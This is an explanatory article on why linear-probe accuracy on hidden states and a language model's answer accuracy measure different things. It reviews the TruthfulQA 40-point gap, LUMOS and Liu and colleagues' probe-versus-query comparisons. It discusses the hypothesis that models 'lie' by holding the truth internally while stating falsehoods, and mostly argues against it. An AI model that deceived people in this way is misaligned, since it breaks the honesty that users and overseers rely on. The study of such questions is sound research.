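# Why linear-probe accuracy and generated-answer accuracy are not comparable measures of what a language model knows

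## What probe accuracy and answer accuracy each measure

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment (token) it reads. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the logits determine what it writes. Researchers can record hidden states and train a small classifier to predict a label from them. The classifier is a linear probe if it only takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off.

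Since the early 2020s, several groups have trained probes to separate true answers from false ones, and have found that the probes are right more often than the model's own answers. In 2023, one group measured a gap of 40 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers concluded from results like these that models "lie". A milder and more common conclusion is that models know more than their answers show.

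Both conclusions depend on the probe-output gap, which is the difference between the probe's score and the score from an output readout. An output readout is any measure that uses only the text the model emits or the probabilities it gives to tokens. The gap measures unexpressed knowledge only if the two scores come from the same test, and they usually don't.

### One question, two procedures

Liu and colleagues give the example question "Is Sting a police officer?" (Sting sang for a band called The Police). The language model assigns a high probability to "yes", while a probe on its hidden states predicts "no".

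To build such a probe, a researcher starts with many other questions whose answers are known, and pairs each with a given answer: "Is Paris in France? Yes" gets the label 1, "Is Paris in France? No" gets the label 0. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, a study of what the open OLMo 2 models retain from their training data, make exactly one correct and one incorrect pair per question, and take the incorrect answer from the model's own mistakes where it made any. The model then reads each pair, and the researcher records the hidden state $h$ at the last token. Logistic regression finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

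$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

comes out near 1 for correct pairs and near 0 for incorrect ones. The researcher repeats this for every layer, keeps the layer that does best on a development set, and scores that one probe on questions it has never met. Only now does Sting come in: the probe gets the hidden state for "Is Sting a police officer? No" and returns a number.

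To measure answer accuracy, the researcher puts the question in a prompt and scores the model's output. In a forced-choice test, the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, here "yes" and "no", and counts the more probable one as the answer. In a free-form test, the model writes its own answer, and a person, a program or another model grades it. The test is zero-shot if the prompt contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains a few. Most comparisons in this literature compare a trained probe with zero-shot answers.

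### Where the two tests differ

The most obvious difference is that the probe is trained on labelled examples. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show this unusually clearly in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, although their task has nothing to do with facts. They added an artificial vector to the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked which sentence had been altered. They tested an early checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published weights from every stage of training. A nine-way probe trained on 288 labelled trials found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model, given no labelled examples, scored 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The gap fell from 87 points to under 10, almost entirely because the model's score rose. The labelled trials had defined the task for the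 probe at both stages, but the model had only the wording of the question, and the early checkpoint may not yet have been able to follow an instruction.

The labels also determine the probe's cut-off, because training sets $b$ along with $w$ to separate the correct examples from the incorrect ones. The model's answer changes where the logits of its two answer tokens are equal, and nobody has adjusted that point for the test. Researchers sometimes give the advantage of a tuned cut-off to the methods they compare with the probe instead. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports accuracies for probes at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and for the rival methods at the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the cut-off was chosen and with what data.

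The two measures also differ because a probe tests whether an answer can be judged, while a free-form test requires the model to produce one. If the question is the capital of Australia, the probe's input already contains the word "Canberra", but the model in a free-form test has to come up with it. A student who can recognise the right answer in an exam but could not have written it down knows something, though we would not say the student was hiding it.

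Judging also changes the number of options, and therefore the score from guessing. Guessing gets 50% when each question comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, and 25% when it comes with four options. If the four options are instead judged true or false separately, a judge that always says "false" gets 75%. The same ability produces different scores depending on the number of options. If a scoring method ranks the correct answer above a randomly drawn wrong one 80% of the time, it will pick the correct answer out of four between 51% and 80% of the time. The lower figure is 0.8 cubed, which assumes that the three comparisons are independent.

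Even within a single experiment, the chance level can depend on which answers one counts as possible. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a prompt that assigns a task to each of six names and then asks for one name's task. The tasks came from a pool of 25. A probe on the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of open models with public training checkpoints, was right about 38% of the time. That is 9.6 times chance if all 25 tasks count as possible answers, and 2.3 times chance if only the six in the prompt do. Ravulapalli and Chadha use the second, stricter figure.

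Picking the best layer gives the probe several attempts, while the model gets only one. If 32 layers contained no information about the answers, a probe on each would score about 50% on a test of 100 yes/no items, give or take 5 points, and the best of 32 independent probes would score about 60%. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, and choosing the layer on data that isn't used in the test avoids it. Ravulapalli and Chadha discard one of their own older plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, choose the layer using only training data and find that this changes their result by no more than 0.001. Choosing the layer on the test set is a fault, but I wouldn't expect it to explain a gap of tens of points.

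Unlike a probe's output, a free-form answer has to be graded. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer YES or NO to 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The model got 94.3% right in a forced choice and 84.8% in free-form answers. Almost all of the difference comes from 113 responses that contained neither word, which the grading rule counted as wrong.

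A single comparison can combine several of these differences. The abstract of *LUMOS* states that models encode rare facts "with high separability (84%)" yet fail to express them (54%). The 54% is the 7B model's accuracy on four-option questions about entities that occur once in the training data, averaged over eleven responses per question, ten of them randomly sampled. The 84% is the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers, rather than an accuracy, so a probe that returned 0.84 for every answer, right or wrong, would earn the same figure. Ye and colleagues warn that their metrics are "not directly comparable" in absolute value, and they rely mainly on rankings across conditions.

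A second classifier allows a closer comparison. It scores all four options from the model's activations and picks the highest. On rare entities it reaches 75.7%, which narrows the gap from 31 points to 22, though this classifier was still trained on labels that the model was not given. Its accuracy also drops from 90.8% for frequent entities to 75.7% for rare ones, as one would expect of a measure of stored facts. The probe's average probability instead rises slightly, from 82.3% to 84.3%, which makes it hard to read as a measure of how well the model has learned the facts.

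### Ranking, threshold and calibration

A single accuracy figure combines three properties of any method that gives each statement a numerical score, whether the method uses activations or logits.

A ranking orders the statements by score. The usual measure of ranking quality is AUC (also called AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct statement scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct statement scores above every incorrect one.

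The threshold is the score above which the method answers "true". For a model that chooses between two answer tokens, the natural score is the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false", called the logit margin, so the model's own threshold is zero.

A method is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often its answers are right. For example, of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70%, 70% are correct. A perfectly calibrated method can still be useless for telling true statements from false ones. If half the statements are true, a method that assigns 50% to every statement is perfectly calibrated.

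Probe accuracy and answer accuracy can differ widely, as a small invented example shows. A model reads four true and four false statements, with the margins below. The probability it gives to "true" is $\sigma$ of the margin.

| Statement | Margin | Probability of "true" | Probability after multiplying the margin by 0.24 | Answer, threshold 0 | Answer, threshold 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 0.99 | 0.77 | true | true |
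| True | 4 | 0.98 | 0.72 | true | true |
| True | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | true | true |
| True | 3 | 0.95 | 0.67 | true | true |
| False | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.65 | true | false |
| False | 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | true | false |
| False | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.59 | true | false |
| False | 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 | true | false |

Every margin is above zero, so the model answers "true" all eight times and scores 50%. The true statement has the larger margin in each of the 16 possible pairings of a true with a false statement, so the AUC is 1. Moving the threshold to 2.75 raises accuracy to 100% without changing the activations. At the original threshold, a perfect probe on this model would show a probe-output gap of 50 points in accuracy and zero in AUC.

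The model is also badly overconfident, giving an average probability of 91% to answers that are right half the time. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which multiplies all logits by one positive number $\beta$ chosen to fit labelled examples. Here the best fit is about 0.24, which lowers the average confidence to 66%. This doesn't change the answers, because for any positive $\beta$, $\sigma(\beta m)$ exceeds one half exactly when the margin $m$ exceeds zero. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

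Adding a constant, however, can change the model's answers. The adjusted probability $\sigma(am + b)$, with $a$ positive, crosses one half at $m = -b/a$. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = -2.75$ therefore moves the threshold to $m = 2.75$ and changes the model's answers on four of the eight statements. This two-parameter adjustment is also called calibration (Platt scaling, for two classes). When a paper reports that "calibration" raised a model's yes/no accuracy, the threshold must have moved, and it helps to call that step recentring.

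Someone has to find the threshold of 2.75, which is easy with all eight labels. With only two labelled statements, say those with margins of 5 and 2.5, the midpoint is 3.75 and accuracy is only 75%. Someone who knew only that half the statements are true could use the median margin, which is also 2.75, without labels on any individual statement.

AUC and accuracy are also on different scales, which matters when a paper reports AUC for the probe and accuracy for the answers. If we swap the labels of the statements at 3 and 2.5, one of the 16 pairings is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.94. But no threshold classifies more than seven of the eight statements correctly, so accuracy is at most 87.5%.

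Ravulapalli and Chadha put the same thought in terms of information theory. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the final hidden state, $S$ the logits of the candidate answers and $\hat{Z}$ the answer the model gives. The model computes $S$ from $R$ and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$, and computation cannot add information about $Z$, so the uncertainty that remains about $Z$ can only grow along the way:

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z}).$$

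Comparing a probe with the model's answers covers two steps, from hidden state to logits and from logits to answer. Only information lost in the first step would show that the hidden state holds something the logits lack. In one counterexample, $Z$ is 0 or 1, the hidden state equals $Z$, and the two logits are 0 and $Z - 2$. The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0, which is wrong when $Z$ is 1. A probe of the hidden state gets those cases right, but so does reading $Z$ from the second logit, which is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1.

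They also tried the fairer comparison on a real model, training one decoder on the hidden state and another on the candidate logits from the same trials. On 193 errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, the two decoders' losses differed by 0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162, so the hidden state showed no detectable advantage. This is weak evidence because, with about 20 training examples per class, neither decoder reached 20% accuracy on those errors.

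### What "the model knows" can mean

Someone who says a model knows an answer may mean that the information is decodable from its activations, that the model uses the information to compute its output, or that the model can state it when asked. Villuri and colleagues explicitly adopt the first sense. They define a model as knowing a label to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from a hidden state, and as expressing the label to the degree that one can predict it from the answer. This is a sound technical definition, but it can mislead readers who assume the ordinary sense of "know", in which someone who knows a thing can act on it.

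In some settings, a probe can decode information from a network that doesn't know anything. Rubin and colleagues ran their probe on an untrained network with random weights, and it still located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Altering a sentence changes the network's activations even without training, and a probe trained on correct labels can detect that change.

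Probe accuracy also depends on the type of probe, so a linear probe's low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent from the activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that use the activations of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to predict its final answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe was 31.85% accurate, while an attention probe, which learns which tokens to draw on, was 87.98% accurate.

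A high probe score does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Later layers may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who erased information about parts of speech and other linguistic features from a model's activations. They found that how well a probe could decode a feature did not reliably predict how much erasing it hurt the model's performance.

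A probe may also detect a property other than the one it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) considers a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activations identify the word, from which the category follows. A probe for truth could similarly rely on differences between the true and false statements in a dataset, such as how common their wording is or how often they contain "not". With thousands of activations and enough labels, the classifier may also learn part of the task from the labels.

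A linear probe's success suggests that a model could use the information the probe extracts, but it doesn't show that the model does use it. Later layers could easily pick up what a weighted sum can extract, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) accordingly treats successful probing as a test of both whether information is present in the model and whether the model could use it. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the common, stronger assumption that a linear probe reveals features the model really uses, while a more complex probe may infer features the model doesn't use.

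Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing that information and observing the output. Millière draws on the philosophy of representation to set three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents a feature: the pattern correlates with the feature, the system relies on the pattern to do the task, and the system can misrepresent the feature. Probe accuracy measures only the correlation. If performance falls when the information is erased, that is evidence that the model relies on it. If shifting the pattern towards the correct value fixes mistakes, the pattern was probably misrepresenting the feature.

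Ravulapalli and Chadha made such a repair on the name-and-task prompts. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's by adding a vector half as long as the hidden state. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 66.8% of the errors, while an equally large push in a wrong direction corrected 7.7%. The probe's direction can clearly steer the answer. They rightly do not claim that the model relies on that direction without the push, because a push that large may change the output through a route the model does not normally use.

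Whether a model can state an answer depends on how it is tested. Rubin and colleagues altered one sentence inside the fully trained OLMo 3 base model and asked which sentence had changed. The model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the alteration at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later, with the same question and the same relative strength. Someone who ran only the second test would have concluded that the model usually cannot say which sentence changed.

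## The 40-point gap reported on TruthfulQA in 2023

The 40-point figure comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), a study of LLaMA-7B, Meta's open model with 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues wanted to measure how much a network "knows" that it does not express in its answers, so they used the difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy. On TruthfulQA they reported "a full 40% difference". They took this as a sign of a major gap between the information in the model's intermediate layers and the information in its output. Most of the paper is about narrowing that gap by changing the model's activations during generation.

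### How TruthfulQA scores a model

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories. They were meant to lead a model that imitates web text well to repeat popular falsehoods. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried draft questions on GPT-3, discarded those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

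A low output score is therefore partly a result of how the benchmark was designed, and nobody selected the questions to be hard for a probe. The filtering step mattered little for models other than GPT-3. GPT-J, for example, had an average truth score of 0.26 on all questions and 0.29 on the untested ones. The choice of subject matters much more. Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities LLaMA-7B gives to a correct answer and to a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The correct answer had the higher probability on 89.6% of questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and on 46.6% of questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

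TruthfulQA has two scoring tracks. In the main one, the model writes an answer, which counts as true if it contains no false claims. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model that always declined to answer would score 100%. A second grade therefore records whether the answer is informative, and many papers report the product of the two grades.

Changing only the prompt can greatly change the share of answers graded true. Lin and colleagues got 20.4% true answers from the largest GPT-3 with their default prompt and 58.1% with one that encouraged truthfulness. That 38-point rise is about as large as the gap that Li and colleagues reported, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

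In the multiple-choice track, the researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options side by side. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the model scores a point if the true answer is the most probable. There are usually four or five false answers and one true one, so guessing scores roughly a fifth. This procedure measures which answer the model would be most likely to write, not whether it judges an answer to be true. Lin and colleagues had picked the false answers because they were likely in web text, and none of the models they tested in 2021 did significantly better than guessing.

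LLaMA-7B's answers were true 31.6% of the time in the main track, and it scored 25.7% in multiple choice. About 97% of its answers were informative, so its true answers were mostly real attempts rather than refusals. GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned on human grades, did most of the grading. Li and colleagues compared GPT-judge with human grading and found that it slightly overestimates truthfulness, so harsh grading does not explain the low score.

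### The probe's 83.3% and the missing pair of numbers

Li and colleagues split the benchmark into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on each pair and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, and LLaMA-7B has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. They trained one linear probe per head, 1,024 in all, on a random four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth. The probes for many heads did no better than chance. The best probe, for the 18th head of the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly.

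Subtracting the free-form score from 83.3% gives a gap of 51.7 points, and subtracting the multiple-choice score gives 57.6. A gap of 40 would need an output score of about 43%, and the paper's text and tables contain no such score for the unmodified model. The 43.5% they do contain would be the wrong number to subtract, because it is the product of truth and informativeness after Li and colleagues had altered the activations. The paper doesn't explain where the 40 comes from, which is a problem for anyone who wants to cite it. The published scores still support the claim that there is a gap, since they imply one larger than 40 points.

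### What the mismatches are worth

A classifier that labels every answer false would score about 56%, because the average question comes with 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones. The best head beats that score by 27 points, and it beats the 50% that Li and colleagues give for random guessing by 33. The free-form track has no comparable baseline, because nobody can say what share of a model's sentences would be true if it guessed.

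Li and colleagues chose the best of 1,024 attention heads using the same held-out pairs on which they reported its 83.3% accuracy. With about 1,180 pairs, the standard error of that figure is about 1.1 points. If all heads were equally good and their errors independent, picking the highest score would raise the reported accuracy by three to four points. The real effect is probably smaller, because the heads differ widely. They also trained a single probe on the outputs of all heads together, which removes the choice of head, and it reached 84.4%.

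The two tests also give LLaMA-7B the question in different contexts. For free-form answers, the question follows a prompt containing instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths, along with six worked examples about unrelated trivia. Lin and colleagues still call this zero-shot because none of the examples come from TruthfulQA. The probe's activations come from the question and answer alone. It's hard to say which test's score benefits from this difference.

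The change from two classes to five options is easier to quantify. Suppose that the probe's scores for true and false answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread and with means $d$ standard deviations apart. If half the answers are true, the best threshold is halfway between the means, and accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 83.3% then implies $d \approx 1.93$.

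To pick the one true answer out of five, the probe has to give it a higher score than all four false ones. If the true answer's score is $x$, four independent false answers all fall below it with probability $\Phi(x)^4$. Averaging over the possible values of $x$, with $\varphi$ for the normal density, gives

$$P_5 = \int \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^4\,dx \approx 0.77.$$

A probe that is right on 83.3% of single answers should find the true answer among five about 77% of the time, or among six about 74% of the time. Adjusting for the fact that 56% of the answers are false changes these estimates by less than half a point. Switching from single answers to a choice among five therefore lowers the probe's expected accuracy by about six points, and its lead over the model's 25.7% shrinks from 58 points to 51.

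One can instead convert the model's score to the true/false scale. A score of 25.7% with five options corresponds to $d \approx 0.23$, or about 55% on single true/false items. The probe's lead is then only 29 points, mostly because the two-class scale has just 50 points between guessing and a perfect score, while the five-option scale has 80. The probe is still far ahead on either scale, so format can't be the main explanation for the gap.

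The conversion assumes that the false answers to a question get independent scores. That is unlikely. The January 2025 post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, explains that many of TruthfulQA's reference answers are paraphrases of each other. If a probe scores one paraphrase low, it will probably score the others low too, so its five-option accuracy could be somewhat above 77%.

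The paraphrases cause a more serious problem for the 83.3% itself. Li and colleagues describe a random split of pairs, not of questions, so answers to the same question can appear in both the training and test sets. If a test answer's question has six other answers, the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.2 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 16,000. A false test answer may well have a reworded version with the same label in the training set, and a probe can classify it correctly because the two are similar.

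The 83.3% comes from the random split of pairs, although Li and colleagues kept training and test questions separate in their intervention experiments. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) uses the same 5,918 pairs and also splits them by question, with 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 407 for testing.

Results from other datasets suggest that such leakage can raise a probe's score by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests hallucination probes on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. With an ordinary split, which puts questions about the same scientist on both sides, scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03 for one type of probe and by 0.14 to 0.19 for another, although a second change in procedure may account for some of the larger rise. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer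 Internal States* (2026), a probe that predicts which of two replies people prefer scored 84.5% when both orderings of a pair could fall on different sides of the split, but between 56% and 62% when each pair was kept together.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset in which each example appears twice, almost unchanged, with opposite labels. A random split gave 24.4% accuracy because the probe assigned each test item the label of its near-copy, while a split that kept each pair together gave 56%. TruthfulQA also has similar answers with opposite labels, since true and false answers to one question share many words, but its closest copies are paraphrases with the same label. Leakage is therefore more likely to have raised the TruthfulQA score than lowered it, possibly by a lot. Rerunning the probe with no question in both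 the training and test sets would show whether it did.

### What the wording of an answer gives away

Even with a clean split, the probe might be relying on how the answers are worded. TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, so its true answers are often denials, such as that nothing in particular happens if you smash a mirror, while its false answers tend to be confident positive claims.

The multiple-choice track was easy to game. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) described a simple decision tree that could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question. One trick is to pick the option least like the others, since several of the false options may be paraphrases of one another. A new version of the benchmark, released in response, has one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all the models tested on both versions did better with two options than with the original set, which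 suggests that the extra options had not been helping them find the answer. LLaMA-7B scored 25.7%, so it was clearly not exploiting any trick.

A probe that reads one answer at a time can't detect which answer differs from the rest, but it can use the answer's wording. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well wording alone predicts whether an answer is correct in the 790 pairs of the two-option version. They trained a logistic regression on six features: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how varied they are. The classifier received neither the question nor any language model activations, and the researchers kept both answers to a question on the same side of the split. Its accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, and its AUC was 0.715.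 Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%, by far the largest drop for any single feature.

Text-only classifiers can do better than this. Namjoo and colleagues cite work by Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose between the two answers without the question, and got 83%. Choosing within a pair is easier than judging one answer, so this result is not equivalent to the probe's 83.3%. Under the same normal model as before, it corresponds to about 75% on single answers. Qwen3-4B can also use facts it learned in training. An answer such as "No, 'cough CPR' is ineffective for heart attacks" reveals its question, and the model may have learned that the answer is true.

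Namjoo and colleagues ran a more telling experiment in which they reversed the cues. They prepared 131 new pairs of answers on the same kinds of misconception, making the true answer a short positive statement and the false one a longer, hedged denial. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of nine frozen models, using all of TruthfulQA, and tested them on these pairs. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%. The one for Llama-3.2-3B, a later and smaller relative of LLaMA-7B, scored 26.7%.

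The same Llama classifier got 63.4% on 131 ordinary factual questions where no one had tried to shape the wording. It got 45.0% on the reversed pairs after training on a subset of 476 TruthfulQA pairs from which Namjoo and colleagues had removed most of the cues, and 24.2% after training on random subsets of the same size. At least for this model, then, much of what a linear classifier learns from TruthfulQA's labels is how true answers are worded.

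The difference between 83.3% and 68.9% does not measure knowledge, because the two figures come from different sets of answers and Namjoo and colleagues did not test the heads of LLaMA-7B. A denial is also often the right reply to a question about a misconception, so a classifier that counts negations is partly tracking something real about the subject. Still, the cue lets a classifier with six features score 19 points above guessing, and the probe can learn from its labels whether negation indicates a true or a false answer, which the model could not do when it answered.

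### Giving the labels to the model

Li and colleagues also report how the model performs when given some labels. In the comparison below, every method except the first used 5% of TruthfulQA's questions (about 41).

| LLaMA-7B | True free-form answers | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
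| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Intervention on activations | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting and intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Putting labelled examples into the prompt raised the share of true free-form answers by 18 points and multiple-choice accuracy by 7. That would cut the gap between probe accuracy and free-form accuracy from 52 points to 34, even though the probe had far more labels, about 4,700 question-answer pairs. But the model may have picked up the same wording patterns from the examples that a probe can pick up in training. Lin and colleagues warned in 2021 that few-shot scores on TruthfulQA would probably overstate how truthful a model is elsewhere, and the same concern applies to the accuracy of a probe trained on the benchmark.

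The intervention is the best evidence that the activations contain something more than an incidental correlation. Li and colleagues took the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. For each head they found the direction $\theta$ that runs from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along it. At every token the model wrote, they changed each head's output $x$ to

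$$x + \alpha\sigma\theta, \qquad \alpha = 15.$$

The intervention raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, pushing in random directions gave only 32.3%, so the gain depends on the direction. The gain also doesn't seem confined to TruthfulQA. Without further tuning, the same intervention raised LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 35.7% to 40.2%, and its score on Natural Questions from 46.6% to 51.3%.

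However, pushing along the difference of averages worked best, giving 45.1% true answers in the comparison with random directions, while pushing along the probe's own weights gave 36.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

The multiple-choice score rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. If the intervention had made the model better at telling true from false, one would expect it to rank the true reference answer first more often. With half of the questions available for finding directions, the score reached 28.8%, still below the 32.5% from few-shot prompting. The intervention seems to change what the model writes more than how it ranks answers written by others.

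Some of the new "true" answers also look more like denials than recovered facts. When asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the unmodified model wrote that Salieri killed him. After the intervention, it wrote that Salieri "was not a contemporary of Mozart", which is false, as both worked in Vienna in the 1780s. Li and colleagues list this among the answers that changed from false to true. The model also declined to answer more often, which is scored as truthful. The truthfulness score rose by 17.5 points, while the product of truthfulness and informativeness rose by 13.

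Finally, the intervention depended on labelled answers to find the directions, so it used outside information about which answers were true. When Li and colleagues used an unsupervised method to find the directions, and labels only to decide which end was "true", they got 34.7% true answers. Forty-one questions can't have taught the model the facts behind the other 776, so some of the improvement probably draws on facts that LLaMA-7B had already learned but that were missing from its answers. But few-shot prompting, with the same share of the questions and no access to the activations, produced about as many true answers as the intervention and a better multiple-choice score.

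## Probes against direct questions: calibration and equal training

Adding labelled examples to LLaMA-7B's prompt closed about a third of the gap between the probe and the free-form answers. In the same year, Liu and colleagues trained a language model on labelled answers before comparing it with a probe. They also compared the two question by question. If a model has knowledge that its answers don't reflect, the model should be confidently wrong and the probe confidently right on many questions.

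Liu and colleagues used GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, a 2021 open model with 6 billion. The questions came from BoolQ, which contains yes/no questions that people typed into Google; SciQ, which contains science exam questions; and CREAK, which contains short true or false claims about people, places and things. For each question, they took one probability from the model's output, which they call a query, and another from a linear probe on its hidden states. The gap between GPT-J's query and probe accuracies differed considerably between two of the collections.

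| GPT-J | Query | Probe | Probe-output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 0.7 points |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 20.6 points |

About half of CREAK's claims are true, so the query did no better there than guessing. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about as well as either the query or the probe. A small gap between the two on BoolQ may therefore mean that neither method worked, rather than that the model was expressing everything it knew.

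### Three kinds of disagreement

In a December 2023 talk on work by Liu and colleagues, Stephen Casper described the interpretation they wanted to test. Under this interpretation, if a model is 70% accurate and a probe on it is 75% accurate, then on about 5% of the questions the model has the truth inside it but outputs something false.

The two accuracies don't support that conclusion, because they don't show how often the methods disagree. If the errors from querying GPT-J on BoolQ were unrelated to the probe's errors, only the probe would be right on about 24% of questions and only the query on about 23%. The methods would disagree on nearly half the questions even though their accuracies differ by less than a percentage point. On CREAK, under the same assumption, only the probe would be right on 35% of claims and only the query on 15%. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates,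 because the real errors are probably related to some extent.

Liu and colleagues therefore plotted the query's probability for the correct answer against the probe's, and divided the disagreements into three kinds. The probabilities in these examples are invented.

- **Confabulation** is disagreement in which one of the two is unsure. The query gives the correct answer 45% and the probe gives it 90%. The model's answer is wrong, but it was close to a coin toss. Casper also uses the term when the probe is the unsure one.
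- **"Deception"** is disagreement in which the query is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, say at 5% and 95%. The question about Sting and the police is of this kind. Casper suggested putting the word in quotation marks, and a confident mistake is certainly not proof of an intention to mislead.
- **Heterogeneity** is disagreement that arises because the two methods are good at different questions. The query gives the correct answer 80% where the probe gives it 30%, while on other questions the probe does better.

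Liu and colleagues use a bar chart to show how common each kind of disagreement is, but they don't print the percentages. Confabulation and heterogeneity account for most of the disagreement. Only CREAK has a noticeable share of "deception", and the probe also makes many errors on that dataset.

If the model were concealing answers, the probe should usually be right when the two confidently disagree. Casper reported that the plots instead look roughly symmetrical, with no marked cluster of questions that the model gets confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Nobody would say a probe was lying when it confidently gave the wrong answer to a question the model got right. If both kinds of disagreement are about equally common, the simplest explanation is that two imperfect methods make different mistakes.

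Liu and colleagues mixed the probabilities from the query and the probe, choosing how much weight to give each, and found that in some cases the mixture was more accurate than either alone. This result supports this explanation, because it would be hard to achieve if the probe were right on every question the query got right, plus a few more. The mixture still doesn't measure what an untrained query can do, because training the probe and choosing the weight require labelled questions.

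### What happens when the model gets training too

For the equal-training test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers from each collection. They then asked it the test questions directly and compared its accuracy with the probe's.

| Collection | Fine-tuned GPT2-XL minus probe |
|---|---|
| SciQ | +6.9 points |
| CREAK | +4.0 points |
| BoolQ | −1.7 points |

The fine-tuned model scored higher on two of the three collections, and its shortfall on BoolQ is small enough to be noise. Even with 3,000 test questions, the difference between two independent accuracies near 65% has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

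Casper explained this result by noting that the probe learns the task from many examples while the model has to do it with none, and that the model tends to do better once both have examples. He also mentioned an unpublished repeat that replaced the supervised objective with contrast consistency, which needs no labels and rewards consistent probabilities, so that a statement and its negation can't both be rated likely. The fine-tuned model did better in that version too, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on labels.

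Even with equal training examples, the two methods are not equally flexible. A linear probe on one GPT2-XL hidden state has 1,600 weights and a constant to adjust, whereas fine-tuning can adjust the model's 1.5 billion parameters. The test is therefore better evidence of whether a model can learn to give the answers than of how efficiently each method uses a label.

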